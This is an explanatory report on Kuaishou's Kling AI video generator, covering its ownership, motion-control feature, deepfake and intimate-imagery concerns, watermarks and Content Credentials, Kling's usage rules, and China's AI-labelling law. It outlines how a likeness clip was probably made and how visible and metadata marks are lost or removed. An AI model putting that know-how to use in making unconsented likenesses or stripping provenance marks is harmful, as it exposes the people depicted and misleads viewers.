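# Kuaishou's Kling video generator: deepfakes, misuse and the labelling of AI video

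## What Kling is and how AI video can be marked

Kling is a commercial AI video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou Technology. Kuaishou's short-video app averaged 417 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Kling users type a description, upload pictures, or do both, and the service generates a clip that can pass for filmed footage. Much of the concern about Kling is about image-to-video, which turns an uploaded still into a clip, because the still can be a photograph of a real person. Kuaishou launched Kling in June 2024 and had updated it more than 30 times by July 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Video generation AI creating new niche* (2025).

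### Ownership, users and access

Kuaishou made Kling a separate business unit in April 2025, according to Tech Edition's *China’s Kling emerges as a serious rival to Google Veo*. The company behind the service is now Beijing Kling Technology (TechNode, *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment*, 2026). Kuaishou sold part of the business to outside investors in a share sale that closed on 30 October 2026 and raised about 19.8 billion yuan ($2.9 billion), as 李 (2026) reported from Kuaishou's stock-exchange notice in *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生*. Lucky Labs, the controlling shareholder, now holds 66.68% of the shares and 52.45% of the votes. It appears to be the vehicle for Kuaishou's stake, which is about 68% according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*, and Kuaishou still includes Kling in its consolidated accounts. Kling's chief executive, Gai Kun, has only 3.02% of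 the shares but 23.72% of the votes. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu each own less than 2%, and several Chinese state funds also invested.

Kuaishou's last published user count is about a year old. In *Kling AI Annualized Revenue Run Rate Hits USD240 Million in December 2025*, Kuaishou reported more than 60 million creators, 600 million videos and 30,000 enterprise users. Five months earlier it had reported 45 million creators and 200 million videos, so the number of videos had tripled while the number of creators had grown by a third. The wording suggests that these are running totals rather than monthly users. Kling's website still displayed "60M+" users next to its newest features in November 2026, but the true figure is probably higher.

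Anyone can use Kling on its website or in its phone app, with a free tier or a paid subscription. Businesses and developers can also connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). Kling opened the API for its newest model, Kling 4.0, to customers worldwide on 28 October 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Some API customers resell access inside their own products. Adobe's *Generate videos using Kling*, for instance, explains how to make Kling clips in Adobe's Firefly video editor. In a 2025 company release on Barchart, an executive of fal, a platform that hosts AI models, said fal's work with Kling served users mainly in the United States and Europe.

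These indirect sales, made through Kling's API, brought in about 60% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 30% a year earlier, according to internal figures in 每日经济新闻's *冲刺“全球视频大模型第一股”！每经独家透视可灵AI* (2026). A few very large customers accounted for more than 80% of the API income, or roughly half of Kling's total revenue. Eight of the ten largest were outside China, including AI video apps. Kling told the newspaper that these customers are mostly general AI platforms used by countless small professional creators. A person can therefore make a Kling clip without opening a Kling account, which makes the clip harder to trace to its maker.

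Kling's customers send in a request and get back a finished clip, but they never receive the model. It runs on computers that Kuaishou buys or leases. 每日经济新闻 reported planned capital spending of 26 billion yuan for 2026, mostly on computing power for Kling and the group's other large models, with more leasing to follow. Because requests pass through its systems, Kuaishou can refuse a prompt, reject an uploaded photograph, hold back a finished clip or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model loses that power on the day of release, because anyone can download the files and run or modify them without supervision. Kuaishou probably has less control over requests from resellers, because the reseller deals with the user and Kuaishou may see only the reseller's account.

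### How the output came to look filmed

Until late 2025, people usually made AI videos by generating silent pictures and dubbing them by hand. Kling 2.6, released on 3 December 2025, generates voices, sound effects and background noise together with the picture, according to Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model with "Simultaneous Audio-Visual Generation" Capability* (2025). It also introduced a feature that transfers the movements in one video to the person in a picture, which Kling sells as motion control and Caixin Global (2026) calls action controls. Kling 3.0 followed in February 2026 with 15-second clips that could cut between several shots, and Kling promised that characters would look the same throughout, as quoted in ForkLog's *Sora rival masters complex video editing*. In April it added video in 4K, a resolution common in professional production (Kling AI, 2026). Kling 4.0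 went live on 15 October 2026, according to 杨's *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (2026). It doubles the maximum length of a single clip to 30 seconds and accepts up to 15 reference items at once, including pictures, videos and voice samples, to set how people look, move and sound. The official description, reproduced in 杨's *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (2026), also lists stereo sound, closer matching of lips to speech, and dialogue in languages from Chinese and English to Hindi, with a choice of regional accents.

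On Kling AI's *2025 logo* page, the company also offers to extend a clip to two minutes in several passes, and to replace people, products or backgrounds in existing footage. A user can therefore change one element of a real recording and leave most of the picture authentic.

There is little evidence on how well these videos fool people. In *我让香蕉猫去北极拍恐怖片，Kling 4.0还真给拍出来了…* (2026), a reviewer for the Chinese technology channel 差评 tried the new model and wrote that AI video had become hard to tell from the real thing. That is one enthusiastic tester's impression of AI video in general. In a proper test, viewers would sort unlabelled clips into real and generated.

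Given a script full of small details, Kling reproduced about 90% of them, but it put a fork in a police chief's hand where the script called for a ring. The reviewer then fixed the clip by asking Kling to swap the fork for a diamond ring. In another clip, a man scolds a character for pressing a button that the character has not yet pressed. The reviewer caught both mistakes, which depart from the instructions. A viewer who had never seen the instructions would have much less to judge the clips by.

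Viewers cannot tell from the quality of an AI-generated clip alone whether Kling or another model made it. In side-by-side comparisons, Kling 4.0 was competitive with Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 but showed no clear lead, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026), a summary of a report by the technology site The Decoder.

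### What people fear from it

The main concerns about such a tool are false news footage, the use of a person's likeness, and non-consensual intimate imagery.

False news footage is generated or altered video that someone passes off as a record of a real event, such as an air strike or a flood. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. False footage can also be a deepfake, as when it shows a real president giving an invented speech, but it need not show anyone identifiable and might show only an invented explosion in an empty street.

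A likeness is a person's recognisable face, body or voice, and many legal systems protect it against unauthorised use. A model can imitate a likeness from reference pictures and voice samples. The use may be commercial, such as putting an actor's face in an advertisement, and the person can object even if every viewer knows the clip is artificial.

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images or video of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. Here too, the harm does not depend on deception. Labelling a fake sexual video "AI-generated" leaves the person in it just as exposed, so the marks described below help mainly with the first concern and only partly with the other two. For intimate imagery, the developer's ability to refuse the request matters more.

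### Four kinds of mark

Marks on AI video carry provenance, which is information about where a file came from and how it was made and changed. Four kinds of marks are in use.

A brand watermark is a visible logo naming the tool, such as "Kling AI" in a corner of the frame. Kling puts one on clips from its free tier. Anyone can read it without special software, but it is weak proof of a clip's origin. A user can crop or blur it away, and a hoaxer can paste the logo onto a clip from another source or onto real footage they want to discredit.

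An AI label marks content as AI-generated, for people or software to read, and need not name the tool used. It can be a visible notice on or beside the picture, or a field in the metadata, the data stored in a file alongside the picture and sound. A metadata label is found only by someone who inspects the file or a platform that checks uploads automatically. Either kind of label is a declaration by whoever added it, and anyone with basic software can write, alter or delete an ordinary metadata field.

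Content Credentials are signed metadata that record how a video was made or edited. They follow an open standard called C2PA, named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The tool that makes or edits the video writes the record and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes. It then signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with a C2PA checker can recompute the hash and test the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the holder of the key signed the record and the file has not changed since. This does not prove that the record is truthful or that the scene took place, and the person checking still has to decide whether to trust the signer. Because the credentials are stored in the metadata, a copy saved without the metadata usually loses them.

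An invisible watermark is a pattern of small changes that the generator makes to a clip's pixels or sound. People can't perceive the changes, but matching software can detect them, and a well-designed pattern survives ordinary compression and some cropping. Google's version is called SynthID. Only people with access to the right detector can read such a watermark, and developers decide how widely to share their detectors. A positive result is strong evidence that a tool using that watermark produced or altered at least part of the file, but it does not by itself identify the person who made the clip. Detectors occasionally make errors, and heavy editing can destroy the watermark.

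### Why a missing mark does not show that a clip is real

A generated clip can reach a viewer unmarked in several ways. The maker may have used a tool or paid plan that adds no mark, or an open-weight model with the marking code deleted. Someone may have cropped out the logo. A social network may have discarded the metadata when it compressed the upload, and filming a screen with a phone also loses the metadata. Sometimes the clip still has an invisible watermark but the viewer has the wrong detector, since software that looks for one company's watermark will normally not find another's.

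Most real footage also carries no mark, because most cameras and phones now in use do not sign their video. Since both real and AI-generated videos commonly lack a mark, its absence is only weak evidence of whether a video is real.

Suppose a newsroom receives 100 clips, of which 50 are real and 50 AI-generated, and 20 of the generated clips still carry a readable mark. Checking for marks catches those 20 and leaves 80 unmarked clips, of which 30, or 37.5%, are generated. The check is useful because it lowers the share of generated clips from 50%, but an editor who treated all the unmarked clips as genuine would be wrong about more than a third of them.

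The example also overstates how useful the check is, because it ignores motive. People who want to deceive have much more reason to remove a mark than people who post an AI clip as a joke or an artwork. If only 5 of the 50 generated clips kept their marks, 45 of the 95 unmarked clips would be generated, or about 47%, and the editor would have learned almost nothing from the check.

A video without a "Kling AI" logo may still have come from Kling, for instance through a paid account or another company's app. To show that footage is real, an editor needs positive evidence, such as the original file from the person who filmed it or a second recording of the same event from another angle.

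## Real people's faces and bodies in Kling videos

In early January 2026 the Brazilian creator Eder Xavier posted an Instagram clip in which he appeared to turn into one *Stranger Things* actor after another. He reportedly made it with Kling 2.6's motion control, which transfers the movement in one video to the person in a picture. The clip spread widely and drew attention to how easily people can use the feature to copy a real person's likeness.

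### The *Stranger Things* clip

In the clip, Xavier keeps moving while his face, hair, clothes and skin change to those of the cast. Blaze Media's *Matthew McConaughey just trademarked himself. What can you do about deepfakes?* (2026) lists seven characters, including Eleven (played by Millie Bobby Brown) and Hopper (David Harbour). Xavier does not speak. According to the article, he used Kling's motion control, Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro and video-editing software.

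Blaze Media did not say how Xavier used each tool, but Curious Refuge's tutorial for the same two generators, *How to Use Kling 2.6 Motion Control*, shows the probable order. The creator takes the first frame of a video of someone performing and uses Google's Nano Banana Pro to turn it into a picture of a different character. The creator then uploads the picture and the original video to Kling, which generates a clip of the new character making the same movements. Repeating this for each actor and editing the clips together would produce a sequence like Xavier's. If he worked this way, Nano Banana Pro produced the actors' faces and Kling animated them.

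The clip drew 14 million views on X. Complex's *AI-Generated ‘Stranger Things’ Deepfake Videos of the Cast on Zoom Call* reports more than 3.5 million, probably for a single post or from an earlier date. Complex also described a similar clip, with a million views, in which another man becomes Leonardo DiCaprio. It did not name the tool used, so that clip is not evidence about Kling.

Neither outlet reported a response from the actors, Netflix or Kuaishou. On 19 January Kling AI was advertising the feature as "digital puppetry" in its *Ultimate Guide to the Kling VIDEO 2.6 Motion Control* (2026).

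A month later, Netflix did threaten to sue another company, ByteDance, over its video generator Seedance 2.0. Netflix cited detailed reproductions of the *Stranger Things* cast and monsters, according to Variety India's *Netflix calls ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 A ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. It told ByteDance to stop generating such material, remove what existed and cut off third-party access, as TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’* reported. By then ByteDance had promised stronger safeguards. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, also sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. It was the association's first to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026), so Kuaishou had presumably not received one. These letters were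 mainly about the studios' copyright in their shows. An actor's claim to their own face is separate, and a studio may have little reason to pursue it.

### How one performance can drive another person's body

Motion control needs a still picture of the person to animate and a 3- to 30-second video of someone performing. Users can also describe the clothes, lighting or background in text. The Kling Team's *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* explains how the system combines these inputs. It dates from March 2026, so it may describe a later version than the one Xavier used.

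The underlying model is a diffusion transformer, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. Information from the picture guides what the person looks like, and information from the performance guides how they move. The model represents body, face and hand movements separately because a swinging arm and a raised eyebrow need different levels of detail.

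The model has to copy a performer's movement without copying the performer's body. If it copied the joint positions of a tall man waving, a child in the picture would end up with a man's proportions. The Kling Team therefore trained the model to discard the performer's physical attributes and fit the remaining pattern of movement to the pictured body. Another component identifies the action, such as clapping, which helps when the joint positions alone are ambiguous. The Team says the transfer works from adult to child and from human to animal.

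Because identity and movement are separate, users can reuse photographs and performances in any number of combinations. According to Kling AI's motion control page, they can also upload photographs from several angles to keep the face stable when the head turns. Such photographs of film stars are easy to find, and many private people have posted enough of their own.

The Kling Team tested the system on 150 pairs, each combining a picture of one person with a performance by another. Participants compared Kling's clips with those of three rivals and rated each as better, the same or worse. The score is the number of "better or same" ratings divided by the number of "worse or same" ratings, so 1 means an even result. Kling scored 1.56 against Dreamina, 2.95 against Runway Act-Two and 3.07 against Wan-Animate for preserving the pictured person's identity. It was almost level with Dreamina for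 the accuracy of body movement, at 1.05. This was the company's own test, and it measured which clips people preferred, not whether they would have taken the clips for real footage.

*Wan-Animate* (2025) describes an openly released model that can also animate a person from a picture or replace someone in an existing video. Someone could therefore have made a clip like Xavier's without Kling, although Kling probably gave a better result with less effort.

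The Kling Team acknowledged in its own report that people could use the technology to take someone's likeness without permission, invade their privacy or show them doing things they never did. It recommended content filters and watermarks but didn't describe how Kling applies either.

### Why the seams around the face disappear

Older face swaps keep most of a real video and replace only the face. Jiang (2026) explains in *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns* that the software lines up the features of two faces, adjusts for the angle of the head and maps one face onto the other person's head. This leaves a border between generated and filmed skin. If the lighting doesn't match or the alignment slips as the head turns, the border may flicker or warp, which detectors could look for.

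Motion control generates the face together with the neck, hair, clothes and surroundings, so there is no join with a filmed head for a detector to find. In *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, Siwei Lyu (2026), a computer scientist who researches deepfakes, describes the same change across recent video generators, which produce stable faces without the distortions around the eyes and jawline that once gave deepfakes away.

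Kling AI's marketing guide *10 Groundbreaking Use Cases for Kling VIDEO 2.6 Motion Control in Marketing* (2026) warns that the model may invent fingers if the picture hides the hands. Faces can also warp when a close-up portrait is paired with a full-body performance. But someone who wants to deceive can discard the bad clips and post the good one, so viewers will see fewer errors than the model makes. Lyu expects the main defence to shift from human judgement to forensic software and signed provenance data such as Content Credentials.

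### The warnings, and Thorbecke's test

After the clip spread, Emmanuelle Saliba, of the deepfake-detection company GetReal Security, and Yu Chen, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, warned of potential abuse. Chen argued that responsibility for preventing abuse must be shared.

Xavier's clip supports Chen's view. Google could have refused to make pictures of the actors, Kuaishou could have refused to animate them, and X could have labelled or removed the copies, but none of them controlled the whole process. The weakness of this argument is that each company can blame the others. Kuaishou's share of the responsibility is at least easy to define, because it receives the picture and the performance together, before any clip exists.

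In a Bloomberg column, which appeared in The Star as *Chinese AI videos used to look fake. Now they look like money*, Catherine Thorbecke described using Kling to make a realistic five-second clip of Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, dancing, which took minutes. She also animated pictures of people she knew. Her clips were harmless, but they show that Kling let a user animate a serving head of government, whatever its rules on likeness said at the time. One user's experience in early 2026 cannot show how often Kling refused such requests or whether it has since become stricter.

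Thorbecke also cited figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower showing that, after motion control went viral, Kling's monthly users rose from 3 million in December 2025 to 7.7 million in January 2026. The column gives the increase as 110%, but the two figures imply about 157%. Motion control probably contributed a good deal, but Kling 2.6 had also introduced generated sound in December, and these figures don't show how much each feature contributed.

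She advised Kuaishou to invest heavily in guardrails against abuse and copyright infringement before regulators force it to. Kuaishou's incentives are mixed, because the clips that worried people also advertised the product. Kling's website still has a page titled *face swap multiple faces*, which invites visitors to explore face-swap ideas and make their own. Many of the examples are surreal or artistic, and swapping faces with consent is harmless, but nothing on the page discourages people from using a stranger's photograph.

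### Film, advertising and consenting performers

Motion control also has many legitimate uses. Kling AI suggests animating a brand's mascot from a staff member's movements, or reusing one actor's picture in several countries with different gestures, such as a bow for Japan and a wave for the United States. A solo creator can play every character in a story. Filmmakers promoted Kling at the Cannes film market in 2026, according to the openPR press release *Global Filmmakers Are Leveraging Kling AI to Push the Boundaries of Storytelling* (2026). These accounts are promotional, but the savings they describe are plausible, because a small studio can try a stunt or a costume without paying for another day of filming.

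Such productions can require consent from both the performer and the person in the picture. The performer usually knows what the recording is for, but the person in the picture may know nothing about it, and may have agreed to be photographed long before anyone could animate a photograph. Kling AI's suggestion that brands animate old campaign photographs raises this problem, since a model who posed for a poster decades ago did not agree to be shown speaking in a video.

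After Hollywood actors went on strike in 2023, their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get informed consent and pay fairly for digital replicas, according to Fortune (2026). The agreement covers studios and union members, so it does not bind a hobbyist with a Kling account. That is one reason the union wants Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone in the United States ownership of their voice and likeness.

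In October 2026, a Chinese shopping account used an AI imitation of the actress Wu Yue without her consent to promote skincare products and sold more than 16,000 sets, according to *AI换脸明星带货泛滥，维权难点到底在哪？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, 央视网. The video carried an AI label. The report did not name the tool, but it said China's main video models generally prohibit unauthorised videos of celebrities. Even so, some online shops were offering to make a video of any star for a fee.

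### Sexual imagery and the evidence about Kling

The most serious charge against Chinese video generators is that people use them to make non-consensual intimate imagery. In March 2025, 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* reported that several generators, mostly Chinese, lacked the most basic protections and that online communities were using them to turn a single photograph of a person into a sexual video. The investigation's opening names Pixverse, and a summary, CyberMaterial's *AI Tools Fuel Nonconsensual Porn Creation* (2025), adds Hailuo, the American generator Pika and Tencent's open model HunyuanVideo. Neither the opening nor the summary mentions Kling. The investigation is good evidence that commercial video services can fail in this way, but the fact that Kling is also Chinese does not justify extending the charge to it.

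In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (December 2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues argued that a few open-weight models had become the main tools for making realistic sexual deepfake videos. They began with ten families of open-weight video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They then searched for each name on six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content, and on CivitAI, a site where people share modified models and the resulting videos. They also searched an archive of CivitAI's models.

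The table gives the share of sexual results for three of the families, with their share of ordinary results in brackets.

| Model family | Reddit posts | Models on CivitAI and the archive | Videos on CivitAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40.1% (15.8%) | 62.0% (41.2%) | 94.1% (90.6%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (24.0%) | 7.8% (8.8%) | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6.0% (8.7%) | 15.9% (23.7%) | 4.9% (3.3%) |

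Wan has a very large lead among sexual videos on CivitAI, but its lead among ordinary videos there is almost as large, so much of it reflects the model's general popularity. On Reddit, Wan's share of the sexual results was two and a half times its share of the ordinary ones. Hobbyists adopted Wan quickly. The first version was popular for AI pornography about 24 hours after its release, according to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*.

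These figures have two limits. Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual content of all kinds and assumed that non-consensual material follows the same pattern, because searching for the latter would have been unethical and possibly illegal. The percentages also compare open-weight models only with one another, so they do not measure whether open models produce more abuse than closed services. 404 Media had reported that most of the videos it found came from mainstream commercial tools. The comparison did not include Kling, so its absence from the results is not evidence that it is misused less.

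The paper helps explain why a closed service like Kling, whose owner can screen requests, should be easier to protect from misuse than an open-weight model, which people can retrain on sexual material and then share. OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 closed in 2022 and filtered prompts and images. Researchers found gaps in its filters, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no successful large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people.

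By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI deliberately allowed sexual video on Grok, its closed system. When the researchers added Grok to their Reddit sample, it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions. Soon afterwards, users of its image-editing feature were producing as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour, many of them of real people who had not consented. Keeping a model closed gives the company the means to prevent abuse, but the outcome depends on whether the company uses them.

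The best evidence about Kling would be an outside test of how often it blocks sexual requests involving real people, including requests made through resellers. Reports about Kuaishou's separate short-video app are poor evidence about Kling because people can upload clips there from any generator. For example, an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global (2026) called that app, along with Douyin and Bilibili, a "dumping ground" for illegal AI content.

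## Kling's written rules and its labels

Kling bans pornography, but it has no general rule that users must get people's consent before putting them in a video. Most of the rules for its international service are in Kling AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 21 April, and its *Community Guidelines* (2026), which took effect on 8 September. Both are newer than the *Stranger Things* clip, so they do not show which rules applied when Xavier made it.

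### What users may not make

The Guidelines prohibit any depiction of sexual acts, and explicit depictions of private body parts in a sexual context. The ban covers both real and invented people, so a moderator does not need to find out whether the person in a clip consented. Another clause prohibits image-based sexual abuse, including non-consensual intimate imagery.

The wording of Kling's rules leaves unclear whether they prohibit a clip of a real woman dancing in her underwear. The first clause might not cover it, because the clip shows neither a sexual act nor private parts. The clip could still count as image-based sexual abuse or harassment, and the Terms let Kling act against anything it considers objectionable.

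The rules on minors are clearer. They cover everyone under 18, including fictional children and animated or edited depictions. Kling promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but for other violations it promises only to cooperate with the authorities if the conduct is criminal.

The Guidelines prohibit false information intended to interfere with an election, such as false claims about voting rules, candidate eligibility or results. The examples don't include a fake speech by a candidate, but the list is open-ended, and the ban would probably cover such a video if its maker meant to influence the vote. A broader clause prohibits fabricated information of any kind, whatever the maker intended. The Terms also forbid any political use without Kling's written consent, which, read literally, includes an honest campaign advertisement. Kling therefore has grounds to remove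 almost any political video, and the rules give little indication of which ones it would remove.

Kling's rules against impersonation mostly cover users who pretend to be someone else. The Terms forbid users to impersonate a person or organisation or to misrepresent their connection with one. The Guidelines forbid posing as a government agency, official news outlet or health authority to spread misleading information that could cause panic, and registering an account under someone else's identity. A man who posts a fake clip of his neighbour under his own name is not pretending to be the neighbour. A moderator could interpret "impersonate" broadly enough to cover the clip, but the surrounding text suggests that the rule concerns the user's own identity.

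### Whether users need a person's consent

Under Kling's Terms, anyone who uploads a photograph promises that they own the intellectual property in it or have permission from the owner, normally the photographer. They also promise not to infringe anyone else's rights, including "personality rights", which usually protect a person's name, image and voice. This second promise requires only that the user stay within the law, so their obligations to the person in the photograph depend on the country.

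The Guidelines prohibit insults, defamation, personal attacks and threats that infringe a person's reputation, privacy or likeness. A flattering fake is none of these, so Thorbecke's clip of Japan's prime minister dancing, for example, would not clearly break this rule. The Guidelines also encourage users to respect other people's likeness, but they list this as a principle rather than a prohibition.

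None of the three documents outright requires consent to depict a real adult. Kling AI's *Terms of Paid Service* (2026) comes closest. It requires users who upload or generate sensitive personal information to follow the applicable law, "including obtaining legal and valid consent from the affected individual". The clause does not specify whether an ordinary photograph of a face counts as sensitive.

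Kuaishou's *“可灵 AI”API 付费服务协议*, an undated agreement for businesses that buy API access for use in mainland China, has a similar clause for adults and a stricter one for children, which requires customers to get consent to use a minor's likeness or voice. The lack of a consent rule for adults matters less in China because Article 1019 of the Civil Code generally forbids making, using or publishing a person's portrait without their consent, so a promise to obey the law is close to a consent rule. That promise protects people less in countries with weak likeness laws.

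The person in the photograph also has no rights under the Terms, which only the parties to the agreement can enforce, and would have to rely on local law. The uploader gives Kling a licence to use the photograph and the resulting clip, including to train its models. If the uploader publishes the clip on Kling, other users may be able to download it or use it as reference material for new clips, depending on the settings. The uploader can withdraw the licence by email, but the Terms don't give the person pictured that option.

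### Complaints, penalties and missing figures

Kling uses software and human moderators to look for violations, and it accepts reports from users. It also screens at least some API requests. Kling AI's developer page *Text to Video* lists triggering the platform's "content risk control" as an example of why a request might fail.

The penalties in the Guidelines range from refusing to generate a clip to closing the account without a refund. Users can appeal by email if they think Kling closed their account by mistake. The rules set no deadline for a decision and do not provide for an outside reviewer.

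The complaints procedure for copyright is much more detailed than anything for likeness. The Terms list what a copyright owner must send, including a signature, a description of the work, the location of the infringing material and a statement under penalty of perjury that the sender owns the copyright. The accused user can file a counter-notice. A person in someone else's photograph usually cannot use this procedure, because the photographer normally owns the copyright. Someone whose own selfie was misused probably could, but they would have to present an injury to their privacy or dignity as a copyright dispute.

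Neither the Terms nor the Guidelines contain an equivalent procedure for likeness or intimate images. A victim can write to the general support address, and the Terms allow Kling to remove material after anyone complains. The paid terms also allow removal after a verified complaint about portrait rights. Both clauses permit Kling to act but don't require it to do so by a certain time. A deadline would matter most for intimate imagery, because the longer it stays online, the more chances people have to copy it, and Kling can delete only the copies on its own service.

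The rules include no figures for refused requests, removed clips, closed accounts or successful appeals, so they do not show how strictly Kling applies them.

### Paying to remove the logo

The Terms require anyone who shares a Kling clip to show the Kling name or logo unless Kling has given written permission to leave it out. If the clip has no logo, the user must name Kling somewhere prominent, such as the title. On their own, these terms seem to require every shared Kling video to be labelled as made with Kling.

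The paid terms list "watermark removal" among the benefits of membership, give members the right to remove brand watermarks, and require only non-members to show the brand. They override the general Terms where the two conflict. Members may also use their clips commercially, which the general Terms forbid without permission. The logo therefore works mainly as advertising on free clips, since a person planning a serious deception can subscribe and remove it.

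API customers can get videos without a watermark. Kling AI's instructions for developers list the watermark as an optional setting, and if a customer turns it on, Kling returns links to both a watermarked copy and a clean one. The page covers models up to Kling 3.0 and belongs to a model that Kling planned to retire in September 2026, so the newest API may work differently. The same setting appears in Kling AI's *Image Generation*, the instructions for its 3.0 image models.

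Alibaba Cloud's *Kling*, a guide for customers who use the model through Alibaba's Beijing data centres, is more explicit about the watermark, which is off by default. Turning it on produces a second copy with "Kling AI" in the lower-right corner. Since most of Kling's revenue in early 2026 came from indirect sales like these, a large share of its output may never have had a visible watermark.

The Guidelines prohibit removing, altering or hiding AI labels without authorisation. The membership benefit covers only brand watermarks, so a subscriber may delete the logo but not a notice that the clip is AI-generated. The Guidelines do not define an AI label or explain who can authorise its removal. If the logo is the only visible sign that a clip is AI-generated, a subscriber can remove it without breaking either rule, and viewers will then see no such sign.

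### China's labelling law

China requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. The main rules are in the China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The technical details are in a mandatory national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (GB 45438-2025). Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

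The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* defines an explicit label as text, sound or graphics that users can perceive. Services that generate realistic video must put one on the opening frame. The text must combine "AI" or its Chinese equivalent with a word meaning "generated" or "synthesised". It must stay on screen for at least two seconds, with characters at least 5% as high as the shorter side of the picture, or 54 pixels in a 1080p video. A "Kling AI" logo alone probably doesn't meet these requirements, because it names a product without indicating that the clip is generated.

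An implicit label is data in the file that users do not easily notice. The standard puts it in a metadata field named "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The field records whether the content is AI-generated, which company produced it and the content's identifying number. It also has matching entries for the platform that distributes the file, and reserved space where companies can store a code to protect the information from tampering.

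Platforms have to check uploads for this metadata. If it is present, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, the notice should state that the content may be AI-generated. If both are missing and the platform finds signs of AI, it should label the content as suspected AI-generated material. This system is more realistic than one that relies on metadata alone, but its last step depends on the platform's own detector.

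The most important exception allows a user to ask the generating service for a copy without the visible label. Under the Measures, the service may agree if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep records of who received the copy for at least six months. The exception, which does not cover the metadata, may explain how Alibaba Cloud can lawfully provide Kling clips in Beijing without a visible label. Kuaishou also reminds Chinese API customers in their agreement that they may have to label generated content themselves.

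The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. They set no fines of their own. Internet, telecoms and broadcasting regulators and the police punish violations under existing laws, so the penalty depends on which law applies.

### What remains in a Kling file

Kling appears to add the Chinese metadata outside China too. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined files from ten popular AI tools before uploading them to social networks. The Kling 3.0 file contained an AIGC field with the value 1, the standard's code for content that is definitely AI-generated. A check for Content Credentials returned an error, and the file had no SynthID watermark. The researchers work at universities in the Netherlands and Switzerland, so the file probably came from the international service.

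A larger survey of API output fits this result. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, covers 605 clips from 19 models, including the standard and professional versions of Kling 3.0. The company bought the clips through OpenRouter, which resells access to AI models. Eighteen of the models attached some metadata, and ten identified the vendor in the fields from the Chinese standard. Kling was probably among the ten, given what Rijsbosch and colleagues found.

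A paid download from Kling's website probably has the same field, because the membership benefit removes only the visible logo. Neither study establishes what Kling 4.0 does, because each came out too early or tested models that were too old.

The field is weaker evidence than a verified signature. TokenRhythm Technologies could not test the codes meant to protect the Chinese metadata because it lacked the vendors' methods and keys. Without them, an outsider cannot tell an original field from one copied into another file. ByteDance provides stronger evidence, since all 187 clips that TokenRhythm audited from three versions of Seedance had valid Content Credentials identifying the version that made them. However, in TokenRhythm's tests, re-encoding the video or just moving it into a new file removed the credentials.

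Viewers may not see a label even when the provenance signal is intact. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated content that carried standard provenance signals, platforms labelled only 61% of it.

Without metadata, an investigator can still look for statistical traces in the picture. TokenRhythm Technologies trained classifiers to tell apart each pair of ten models, including standard Kling 3.0, after re-encoding all the clips in the same way. For models from different vendors, the median score was 0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This task was easier than identifying the source of an unknown clip, because each classifier only had to choose between two known models and an investigator would have many more candidates. TokenRhythm concluded that none of these tests was reliable enough to support an accusation.

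### How the Chinese and international services differ

The bigger difference between the two services may be how much Kling knows about its users. A person can open an international account with an email address. In its privacy policy for the Chinese API, Kuaishou cites China's real-name rules and requires a phone number for generative features. API buyers may also have to provide an identity card and a face scan. If someone reports a harmful clip and Kling can match it to an account, the Chinese service should have a much better chance of identifying who made it.

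In the Chinese agreement, Kuaishou also tries to shift responsibility to its API customers, who must answer for what their own customers upload and generate. Kuaishou can demand deletions, suspend the service or keep prepaid fees as a penalty. Under one clause, customers accept that Kuaishou only distributes, transmits and caches data without processing it, and that any infringement is therefore unrelated to Kuaishou. This is hard to reconcile with a service that creates the video, though it would be a normal description of a hosting company. The agreement still names Beijing Kuaishou Technology as the provider, so it probably predates Kling's move into a separate company.

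### A label does not replace permission

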